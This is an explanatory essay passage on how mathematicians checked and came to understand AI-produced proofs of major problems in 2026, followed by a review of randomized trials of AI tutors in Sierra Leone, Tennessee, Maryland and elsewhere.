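A Go player can test an AI's move by playing it, but mathematicians need a proof, because a theorem has to hold in every case. For centuries they accepted a theorem only after experts had read the proof and agreed with it, so the people who confirmed a result had also followed its reasoning. That changed in 2026, when AI systems proved some of the most famous open statements in mathematics, and computers confirmed the proofs before anyone could fully explain them.

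### How a computer checks a proof

A *formal proof* is a proof written as code, which a program such as Lean checks step by step and rejects if any step does not follow. A simple example is the proof that two even numbers always add up to an even number. An even number is twice a whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2*m* and 2*n*, where *m* and *n* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n*, which equals 2(*m* + *n*), so it is also twice a whole number. Lean would accept this argument, written as code, because each step follows from a definition or a rule of arithmetic.

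This proof also shows why the statement is true, but many correct proofs don't. For example, someone could prove that every even number from 4 to 100 is the sum of two primes by listing 49 sums, from 2 + 2 to 3 + 97. The list is a complete proof that a child could check, but it doesn't show why the pattern holds or whether it continues beyond 100.

Mathematicians met the same problem on a larger scale in 1976 with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* describes how they split the proof into thousands of cases and had a computer check each one. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that some papers by people are also too big for one person to understand, with each of 20 authors understanding only their own part. But someone understands each part of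 such a paper.

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 300 years to prove. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Lean confirms only the statement typed at the top of the file, so a person still has to make sure that this is the theorem everyone cares about.

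### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a *blowup*, in which the speed in the equations becomes infinite after a finite time. Real water never does this, so a blowup would mean the equations no longer described it. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

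In September 2026, an internal OpenAI system proved that a blowup can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a 166-page written proof and a version in Lean. As *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates the theorem, for a fluid of any viscosity there is a smooth outside force, acting only in a limited region and for a limited time, that takes the fluid from rest to unlimited speed. The institute's rules allow such a force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper on the harder case with no force.

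The speed can become infinite while the total energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. When the region's width halves in every direction, its volume falls to an eighth. If the speed doubles at the same time, the energy per unit of volume rises fourfold, so the region has half the energy it had before.

About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and putting it into Lean took another 17. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares those 17 hours with a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. He supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work, which for 166 pages gives 40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 hours, or about 66 working years for one person. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are elapsed time on a large computer system rather than labour, but checking a proof is no longer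 the slow part.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) collected reactions from mathematicians who believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract "any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said, "The paper is not written for humans." He complained that it did not explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how one idea led to another. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

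Both men were commenting on the text within two weeks of the announcement, and neither said the ideas were beyond him. OpenAI also produced the text in a hurry. It started work after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, and Buckmaster told NPR that the company's rush to publish had forced him to release his own AI-assisted results early. He admitted that his paper wasn't very well written either, though he thought the introduction at least contained the key ideas.

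On September 11, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard, who signed it, said that mathematicians had always wanted the understanding behind an answer as well as the answer itself. Ten days later, OpenAI set up an independent advisory group to help review and publicise new results. Its members include Martin Hairer, who had also signed the statement. The group may help people read the proofs, but it will not slow their arrival, because it will not advise OpenAI on how fast to pursue new mathematics.

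### Proof digestion

Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, described this situation in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), three weeks before OpenAI's announcement. He divides solving a problem into five stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, and someone writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then absorb it into their own work, and eventually textbooks present it in its best form, which is seldom the original one. He calls the later stages *proof digestion*. AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the rest, so he expects correct proofs to pile up faster than people can absorb them, which he calls *proof indigestion*.

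Tao finds that AI writes mathematics with almost flawless grammar but poor emphasis. It often dwells on trivial steps, hurries past the new ones, and may leave out how a result relates to earlier work. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show the reader where to slow down. He reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was much younger. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

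The Navier–Stokes proof now provides an example of digestion. Two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai rewrote it for human readers. They published the first half in September as Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, and the second in November as Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*. In outline, the proof goes like this:

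1. Start with a swirl that collapses toward a point, keeping almost the same shape as it shrinks and speeds up.
2. This swirl does not quite obey the equations. In a ring around its axis, some of the transfer of momentum that the equations require is missing.
3. Add rapid ripples, called pulses, that supply the missing transfer.
4. The ripples cause errors of their own, so add further corrections, each round leaving a smaller error. What remains at the end is smooth, and it serves as the outside force.

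The third step is possible because ripples can carry momentum steadily in one direction without changing the fluid's average velocity. A ripple pushes fluid back and forth, so its own velocity averages zero. But the momentum a flow carries depends on the product of two components of its velocity, and that product can have a nonzero average. For example, a cosine wave averages zero, but its square is never negative and averages one half.

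Making a ripple *a* times as strong multiplies the momentum it carries by *a*², which can't be negative, so changing its strength can never reverse the direction of the transfer. Combining two kinds of ripple can produce a transfer in any direction between theirs but none outside that range, which mathematicians call a cone. The swirl in the first step must therefore be designed so that the missing transfer falls inside the cone, and this takes up much of the first half of the proof.

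Lean can confirm that the swirl satisfies the inequality that defines the cone. A person who knows about the ripples can also see why the inequality is there, and could guess that the same method would need a similar condition for another equation. Gómez-Serrano was missing this sort of explanation when he asked how one idea fed into another.

Lei and Ren say that they make no original mathematical contribution, but they changed the proof as well as its wording. In Part I, they explain the core of the swirl more clearly by introducing a new, simpler model. In Part II, they calculate the pressure once in each round of corrections, while OpenAI's version also calculates it at intermediate points. People can rarely leave out a step safely unless they know what it was for. Lei and Ren also connect the proof to earlier work on fluid instability and on oscillating solutions. Tao says AI texts often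 neglect such connections.

Other papers have begun to use the result. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* connects OpenAI's construction to a 1998 exact solution of the equations. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (November 2026) examines whether conditions that guarantee smooth flow are consistent with the blowup.

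By December 2026, there was a complete account of the proof written for people, and mathematicians had started to relate the proof to what they already knew. In Tao's terms, it had passed the third stage and entered the fourth. Writing the account took two to three months, while finding the proof and putting it into Lean took less than five days. The clearest sign of understanding would be mathematicians using the ripples on a different problem without AI's help. The last stage will take years. The Clay institute also requires a solution to have been in print for two years and to have won general acceptance before it awards the prize.

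### Seventeen million lines of code

The Riemann hypothesis is about how much the number of primes differs from a formula's prediction. Carl Friedrich Gauss's formula predicts about 78,627 primes below a million (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), and there are actually 78,498. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann linked such errors to the points where a certain function equals zero. He hypothesized that all the important points lie on a single line, which would mean that the errors are as small as they can be.

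On November 20, 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved it. Instead of a conventional paper, he released about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof the next day.

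According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Near the end, he wrote in the note, Claude "far outpaced me". In a footnote he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

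According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), the subject Alpöge had not mastered was higher-rank automorphic forms. This is a recognised field with its own specialists, so he can fill the gap in his preparation by studying. He has promised to write the argument up properly once he understands it.

Even before the proof, other mathematicians had little doubt that the hypothesis was true. In remarks that Hindustan Times quotes from The New York Times, Maynard said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof and said, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." He compared Alpöge to someone who had picked the right volume out of a library of every possible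 book.

The code was far too long to read. At ten lines a minute, its 17 million lines would take about 28,300 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year.

But much of that length had little to do with the ideas. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument needed only 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools for it, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Only one of more than 175,000 files had any comments, and Alpöge said the code was "full of garbage". His claim that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages was a joke, as he explained three days later.

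On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two new versions, which Claude had written under their direction. As Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports, one has about 76,000 lines and the other, meant to be more readable, has about 300,000. At the same reading speed, the times change dramatically:

| Lean proof | Lines | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, original | 17 million | 14 years |
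| Riemann hypothesis, readable version | 300,000 | 3 months |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact version | 76,000 | 3 weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 years |

The last row is a useful comparison because mathematicians have understood Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. The number of lines in a Lean proof is therefore a poor measure of how hard its ideas are.

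Earlier attempts had found that deleting unused code would remove only about 8%, so Sernau had to do more. He replaced defined terms with their definitions until he had one long, flat argument, looked for steps to merge or drop, and then packed the result into definitions again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. At the time of the release, no mathematician had read even the short version from beginning to end.

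Accounts in ordinary mathematical language followed quickly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the core of the proof in 15 steps, which Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises. One of his central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. For example, a whole number divisible by a million and between −1,000 and 1,000 can only be zero. In the Riemann proof, the conflict between these two properties leads to the bounds that the hypothesis requires.

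The November 22 version of Rubinstein's account is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several steps. Two other accounts, which relied heavily on AI, are 1,155 and 1,687 pages long. A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević also used AI to turn the code into an article within days. Slijepčević told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that they had put the proof into words and given it a much more understandable logical structure.

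On November 29, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. Its Lean code assumes three theorems from the literature, and someone still has to check that the code states them correctly. If it does, part of the Riemann proof is reusable. The extension would be weaker evidence that people understand the proof, because AI may have done much of the work.

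### Results that people absorbed quickly

Some AI proofs from the same months were much easier to follow. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. For example, rotating ordinary space about a vertical axis keeps every point of the axis on the axis. The problem asked whether every operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space has a part like this, which it maps into itself, other than the whole space or a single point.

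Claude's paper answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. The proof is five pages long, and a reader has to follow only one construction and the reason it works. That can still take a specialist a long time, but nobody needs a team to make the proof readable.

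The other example is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method for two *n*-by-*n* grids takes about *n*³ steps. In October, OpenAI published a method that takes about *n*^2.25. For grids with 10,000 rows, that reduces a trillion steps to a billion, ignoring constant factors that could make the method slower in practice. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Andreas Maier (2026) reports that outside researchers proved the result again within weeks. They had to reconstruct the argument, which takes more understanding than following it line by line, though this is weaker evidence that they understood it if they relied on AI.

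### Ideas, length and writing

Length alone doesn't explain why people found the other proofs so hard. Lei and Ren's account of the Navier–Stokes proof, which is meant for people, has at least 280 pages, over 100 more than OpenAI's. The readable Lean version of the Riemann proof is four times as long as the compact one. Extra pages make a proof easier to follow when they explain what a step is for, but repeating routine work makes it harder.

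AI proofs are often longer than necessary because they repeat arguments instead of using lemmas, which are smaller results that a mathematician proves once and then cites wherever they are useful. Lemmas can make a proof far shorter, and they also give readers named ideas to follow. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how well formal proofs use lemmas. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the compression available to them, while proofs in MathLib, the library written mainly by people, achieved 73%. The gap was narrower among proofs that call no automated tools, at 55% and 86%.

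*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI proofs tend to rebuild results from their foundations when a human author would cite a known theorem, and suggests that this may make them less intuitive to people used to human conventions. A number theorist can skip the proof of a familiar theorem if it is cited by name, but has to recognise the proof first if it appears in full without the name. Readers who expect this may find the proofs easier to follow, and developers might eliminate the tendency by training AI on human-written proofs.

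AI can also write acceptable, readable proofs, at least for problems much smaller than the Riemann hypothesis. Tao describes the second round of the First Proof project, in which mathematicians gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems and experts judged the answers for correctness and writing. For seven of the problems, at least one system gave an answer that needed only minor revisions or none.

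*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) is more pessimistic. It grants that people can presumably still read OpenAI's proof but predicts others too intricate for anyone to understand in a lifetime. It argues that developers reward a model when the proof checker accepts its work, and nothing in the training favours proofs that people can read. This is a good explanation of why the proofs would be badly written, but it doesn't show that the ideas are out of reach, and developers could change the reward. Sernau's team asked Claude for a readable version of the Riemann proof and had one five days after the original came out.

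The ideas remain difficult even when the writing improves. Rubinstein's 15 steps connect prime numbers with elliptic curves and theta functions, subjects that take years to learn. Even people working without AI have not found a short route. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing his own proof of the hypothesis for months, and his unfinished draft has 900 pages.

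The writing was probably the main obstacle to understanding the Navier–Stokes proof, since two specialists produced a readable account within three months. The Riemann proof had all three problems, of which length was the easiest to fix. The strong reading of the claim still lacks an example of an idea that people could not learn however well someone taught it, and neither proof is one. Both proofs support the middle reading, because people can understand them, but only at a human pace, while new ones keep arriving.

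### What people lose when nobody understands a proof

*A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) asks in what sense mathematicians collectively know a theorem if none of them has read its proof. This question has come up in the number theorist Dongryul Kim's work. OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another prize problem, removed a series of technical difficulties for him, but he said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

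Kim could use the theorem as a patient can take a pill, without knowing how it works. This is not enough for Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, who says in the same report that the task of mathematicians is to understand the fundamental patterns of the world as well as to find answers. She still regards the Riemann proof as largely a human achievement, because AI drew on structures that people had built.

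*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further and argues that a sound AI proof has no value unless it stimulates the work of human mathematicians. Kim's case doesn't quite refute this, because the theorem did help a human mathematician, even though he didn't understand the proof. A proof can therefore be useful to people before they learn anything from it. The paper also grants that AI could write textbooks and answer questions about its discoveries, as a good human teacher would.

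Tao worries that mathematicians will lose practice. He told Metz (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*, that solving problems is like lifting weights, and that AI is like a machine that lifts them for you. On this view, even a beautifully written proof would leave something out, because mathematicians also learn from their failed attempts. Digesting a proof restores some of that practice. Lei and Ren had to rework a difficult argument, though they knew from the start that it would succeed.

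The economist Filipe Campante thinks that human experts could become more valuable as AI's work gets harder to follow. He bases this on an experiment that he and three colleagues ran with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. They asked some readers to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, which made those readers more worried about fakes. The readers then trusted many news platforms less, including the newspaper, but they visited its site more and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. People wanted trustworthy information more when it became scarcer.

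Campante expects something similar in mathematics. If even Tao struggles with a proof, everyone else needs people like Tao more. The analogy is imperfect because newspaper readers wanted to know what was true, and mathematicians can already use Lean to check that. Explanations are now scarce, but human experts compete with AI to provide them. Claude wrote the readable Lean version of its own proof, and AI did much of the work on the long written accounts. Human interpreters will become more valuable only while they explain such proofs better than AI does, or while people need them to judge AI's explanations.

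Some mathematicians want to make explanation a condition of publication. Tao proposes that authors should publish a result only if they can show they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Under that rule, Alpöge could not yet have published. Tao would also regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has checked it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a similar requirement for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and list their authors. The conference listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026,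 about twice as many as in earlier years.

A video is weaker evidence of understanding than a talk in front of experts, because an author could read out an explanation that AI wrote. A live audience could ask what would happen if one of the assumptions changed, and an author who had only rehearsed the explanation would probably be unable to answer.

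## AI tutors and the students they did and did not help

Go professionals and mathematicians could often work out what an AI had left unexplained because they already knew most of the subject. Students usually can't, and they rely on a teacher for the knowledge they lack. Trials of AI tutors therefore test whether an AI can prepare people to understand more, or can only fit its message to what they already understand. These trials can't settle the strong reading, because they cover ordinary school and university subjects, which people can clearly learn. But they are useful evidence about the middle reading, because they measure how much a tutor adds to what students learn in a given time.

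### The zone of proximal development

Vygotsky's *zone of proximal development* is the range of tasks a learner can do with help but not alone. Suppose a pupil can add 1/5 and 2/5 alone, but can add 1/2 and 1/3 only after someone suggests turning both into sixths. The second sum is in her zone, while a calculus problem is beyond it because no hint would get her through. Once she can add such fractions without the hint, her zone moves and may then include equations with fractions.

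This is the middle reading applied to education. A teacher can extend what a pupil is ready for, but has to start from what the pupil can do now, and each step takes time. An AI that only simplified its message until the pupil could follow it would leave her no readier for the next lesson. On the strong reading, some ideas would stay beyond her reach however many steps she took.

The Hechinger Report describes an AI tutor built on this idea for a five-month after-school programming course. The tutor chose problems to suit each student, while a comparison group worked through a fixed set. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* reports that the students with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam without AI. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, was 10 marks, the gain would be 1.5 marks.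 Beginners gained the most. The benefit came almost entirely from students spending more time and making more attempts, so the tutor may have helped mainly by keeping them willing to try.

### Better practice, worse exams

A tutor can help a student solve a problem without teaching her anything. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues showed this in a trial with Turkish high-school students, published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. The students practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version that gave hints, and a third group had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Live in the Future gives these results, relative to the group without AI:

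| Help during practice | Practice score | Later exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

If the students without AI had averaged 60 marks on the exam, those who practised with the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 50.

The ordinary chatbot would solve a problem for anyone who asked. Given 3*x* + 5 = 20, it could reply with the working and the answer, 5. The other version had instructions to guide students through problems, so it might ask what to subtract from both sides and let the student do the subtraction. Its instructions also included the correct solutions and common mistakes from teachers. This version's advantage may therefore have come partly from the chatbot making fewer errors.

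Education researchers distinguish *performance*, what a student can do with a tool, from *learning*, what the student can still do without it. In the trial, practice scores measured performance, and only the exam measured learning. Alp Sungu, who worked on the trial, says in The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* that students use AI "as an answer machine, not as a tool for learning".

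The hints apparently prevented the harm, but they did not raise exam scores above those of students who had practised without AI. Six hours may have been too little time for a benefit to appear. A more capable model with the ordinary chatbot's instructions would solve more of the practice problems correctly and could leave students with even less to do.

Easy access to help can also improve results. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with rewards for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a textbook alone. Students who could use the tutor whenever they liked did better than those who had to read by themselves first. Perhaps the reward motivated them to use the tutor to learn.

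Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports on a Stanford review of 52 studies. Students generally learned more when they used AI for explanations or practice than when they used it to complete their work, but neither use helped consistently.

### Sierra Leone

A trial in Sierra Leone in late 2025 found that pupils learned more maths in classes that used an AI tutor. In *Teaching with Gemini*, Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI (2026) studied 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes. They randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. For eight weeks, these classes used it in two of their four weekly maths lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, sharing a device, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

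Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more in these classes than in the others. If scores follow a bell curve, that difference would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, past about ten others in a group of 100, if the others' scores stayed the same. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488, which would put the same pupil anywhere from the 51st to the 69th percentile.

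*Teaching with Gemini* equates the eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This is weaker evidence against the middle reading than it sounds, because the conversion implies that a typical year adds only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations, and qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone. The trial compared Gemini lessons with ordinary schooling there, so it doesn't show that an AI can teach many times faster than a good human teacher. It also can't separate Gemini's effect from the effects of pair work and class discussion.

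### Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The trial randomly assigned low-performing students to use Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, during daily remedial maths sessions. The site included an AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coached students without giving them answers.

Students given Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. *One Click Away* reports that this is similar to the gains from practising on Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo at least once, but LA School Report quotes the researchers as saying that "engagement was thin". In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a higher estimate of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year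 of active participation. That estimate also includes the benefit of the exercises, so it doesn't show how much Khanmigo added.

The trial is good evidence that students may ignore a tutor. It provides little evidence of how much they could learn from one, because few participants engaged much with Khanmigo.

### Maryland

An AI assistant at the University of Maryland seemed to lower students' grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. They randomly chose half the instructors to give their classes an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that drew on the course materials. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in classes with access to the assistant. Playtech's *AI la facultate* gives this difference as 4.12 points out of 100. Across all courses,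 the difference was 2.88 points and not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Yet only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant, and about 40% of those had only one session. If it had harmed only its users, their scores would have had to fall by about 20 points on average to produce the 2.88-point drop. That is hard to believe, and the University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* says the results held even for students who never used it.

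Access must therefore have affected students in some other way, or the result is misleading. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, who co-wrote the study, suggests in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that offering the assistant may have signalled approval of AI and led students to other chatbots. If so, the trial measured the effect of that signal more than the effect of the tutor. Instructors may also have differed in how strictly they marked, which matters more with 30 instructors than with several hundred.

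Bartanen argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that such low use is reason enough to doubt the findings. He also notes that the assistant normally answered questions directly, and that only two instructors had it set to guide students instead at the end of the term. The trial is a reason not to assume that access to AI will help, but it is very weak evidence about AI tutoring and even weaker evidence about a more capable teacher.

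### Why the results differ

These are the three results on the same scale. The last column shows where each effect would move a student who started in the middle:

| Trial | Effect in standard deviations | New percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | +0.26 | 60th |
| Tennessee | +0.06 to +0.08 | 52nd to 53rd |
| Maryland, same courses | −0.37 | 36th |

One obvious difference is how much students used the tutors. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes used it for at least 12 hours. Researchers call low use of educational software the "five-percent problem", because only about 5% of students use a typical product as its makers recommend. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) found that nearly half the pupils left to use an AI reading tutor by themselves never opened it, even though their schools had set aside time for it. Low use can explain why a tutor has little effect, but not why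 grades would fall.

Pupils who use an AI tutor more do not always learn more because of it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor, among 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week went on to score 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But the pupils who practised more may have been keener, and would have scored well anyway.

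Teachers probably account for much of the high use in Sierra Leone. They chose the aims, wrote the opening prompts and made Gemini part of the lesson. Instructors also shaped the AI in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which measured learning mainly with supervised paper exams. Scores were 0.32 standard deviations higher than in classes without the instructors' AI tools.

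Having an adult in the room is not enough to help pupils learn more from an AI tutor. In the reading trials, some pupils worked beside a human tutor who encouraged them to use the program but did not teach, which added between one and four minutes of use a week. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* likewise concludes that human oversight improves engagement but not achievement. By contrast, the teachers in Sierra Leone planned the task and helped pupils make sense of it afterwards.

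A human tutor may also be better at noticing when a student is stuck. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) reports on a Cambridge experiment in which 149 students attempted maths problems above their level with a human tutor, an AI tutor or a search engine. Between two 20-minute rounds, students' ratings of the problems' difficulty fell by 0.39 points on a five-point scale with a human tutor, 0.16 with the AI tutor and 0.15 with the search engine. These ratings don't show who learned most.

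Whether students seek answers or practice also matters. In Sierra Leone, students focused on getting direct answers in only 5% of conversations, though another Gemini model classified them. At Maryland, about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Some of that 74% were sincere attempts to understand, so the figure doesn't prove that students were avoiding effort.

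According to EdWorkingPapers, the Tennessee students largely stopped using Khanmigo when it wouldn't give them answers. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a tutor that stepped in after a mistake and worked through it with the student. FutureEd explains that students without the AI saw a worked example instead, which they could skim without finding their own error. The AI's benefit on a later test was only marginally significant and came mostly from material students had practised. They may have learned to do those exercises without gaining an idea they could apply elsewhere.

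Prior knowledge also affected how much students gained, but not always in the same direction. In Sierra Leone, the estimated gain was about 0.45 standard deviations for pupils who started one standard deviation above average, and only 0.06 for those who started one below. This resembles the circuit experiment, where expert explanations helped only people who had started well. In the programming course, however, beginners gained most. That tutor adjusted the problems to each student, while Gemini's pupils had to hold a conversation by reading and typing. *Teaching with Gemini* names reading, digital skills and motivation as likely barriers for weaker pupils. Teachers can improve pupils' reading and digital skills, and a tutor that talks could make weak reading less of a barrier.

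The trials differed in country, age, subject and software, so comparing them can't show which explanation for the results matters most. Students' use of the tutors and good lesson design together explain the gains better than the AI's capability does. Students at Maryland could get explanations from a capable model at any hour, but most never asked for one.

### How much faster an AI can teach

To weaken the middle reading, an AI would have to help people learn much faster than good human teachers do. In their GRE study, Northcutt and colleagues found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. They counted gains as equivalent if they differed by up to 0.25 standard deviations either way, which is almost as large as the whole effect in Sierra Leone. One kind of tutor could therefore be noticeably better, but probably not many times better, at least in an hour of test preparation.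 The AI tutors also had little guidance on how to teach, so better instructions might improve them.

A physics experiment at Harvard is more encouraging. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, gave 194 students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class where they solved problems together. The researchers had written the tutor detailed instructions for each lesson. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) gives average scores afterward of 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 in class. Playtech reports that the median learning gain was more than twice as large with the AI, and that students typically spent 49 minutes on the AI lesson, compared with 60 in class.

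Each lesson covered one introductory topic, and it is unclear whether the gain would last or build up over a whole degree. The comparison was with a class, so a human tutor working with one student might have done as well. But suppose AI teaching permanently doubled the pace of learning. In the earlier example of an AI that produces one result a day, the specialist would master 24 results a year instead of 12 and still fall behind by 341 each year. To keep up, she would have to learn about 30 times faster than before.

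## Conspiracy believers and established scientists as audiences

The original claim is about people who reject a message because of superstition or because everyone around them believes something else. They are more stubborn than the students who ignored their AI tutors, who usually had no objection to algebra. A clearer explanation may not help people who refuse to consider it. Researchers have looked for this kind of resistance in conspiracy believers and in the fields of leading scientists, and have found less of it in individuals than many psychologists expected.

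### Reasoning in defence of a group

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, studies *identity-protective cognition*, the tendency to reason in ways that defend the beliefs of one's own group. This can make sense for the individual. One voter's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on crime, but she could lose friends if they disagree with it. She may therefore gain more from agreeing with them than from being right.

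Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this theory against a simpler one, that people reject scientific evidence because they can't follow it. They gave Americans a set of results that is easy to misread. Suppose 300 patients use a new skin cream, and 225 get better while 75 get worse. Of another 100 patients who don't use it, 85 get better and 15 get worse. The patients who used the cream did worse, since 75% of them improved, compared with 85% of those who didn't use it. But the cream can seem to work because 225 is by far the largest number.

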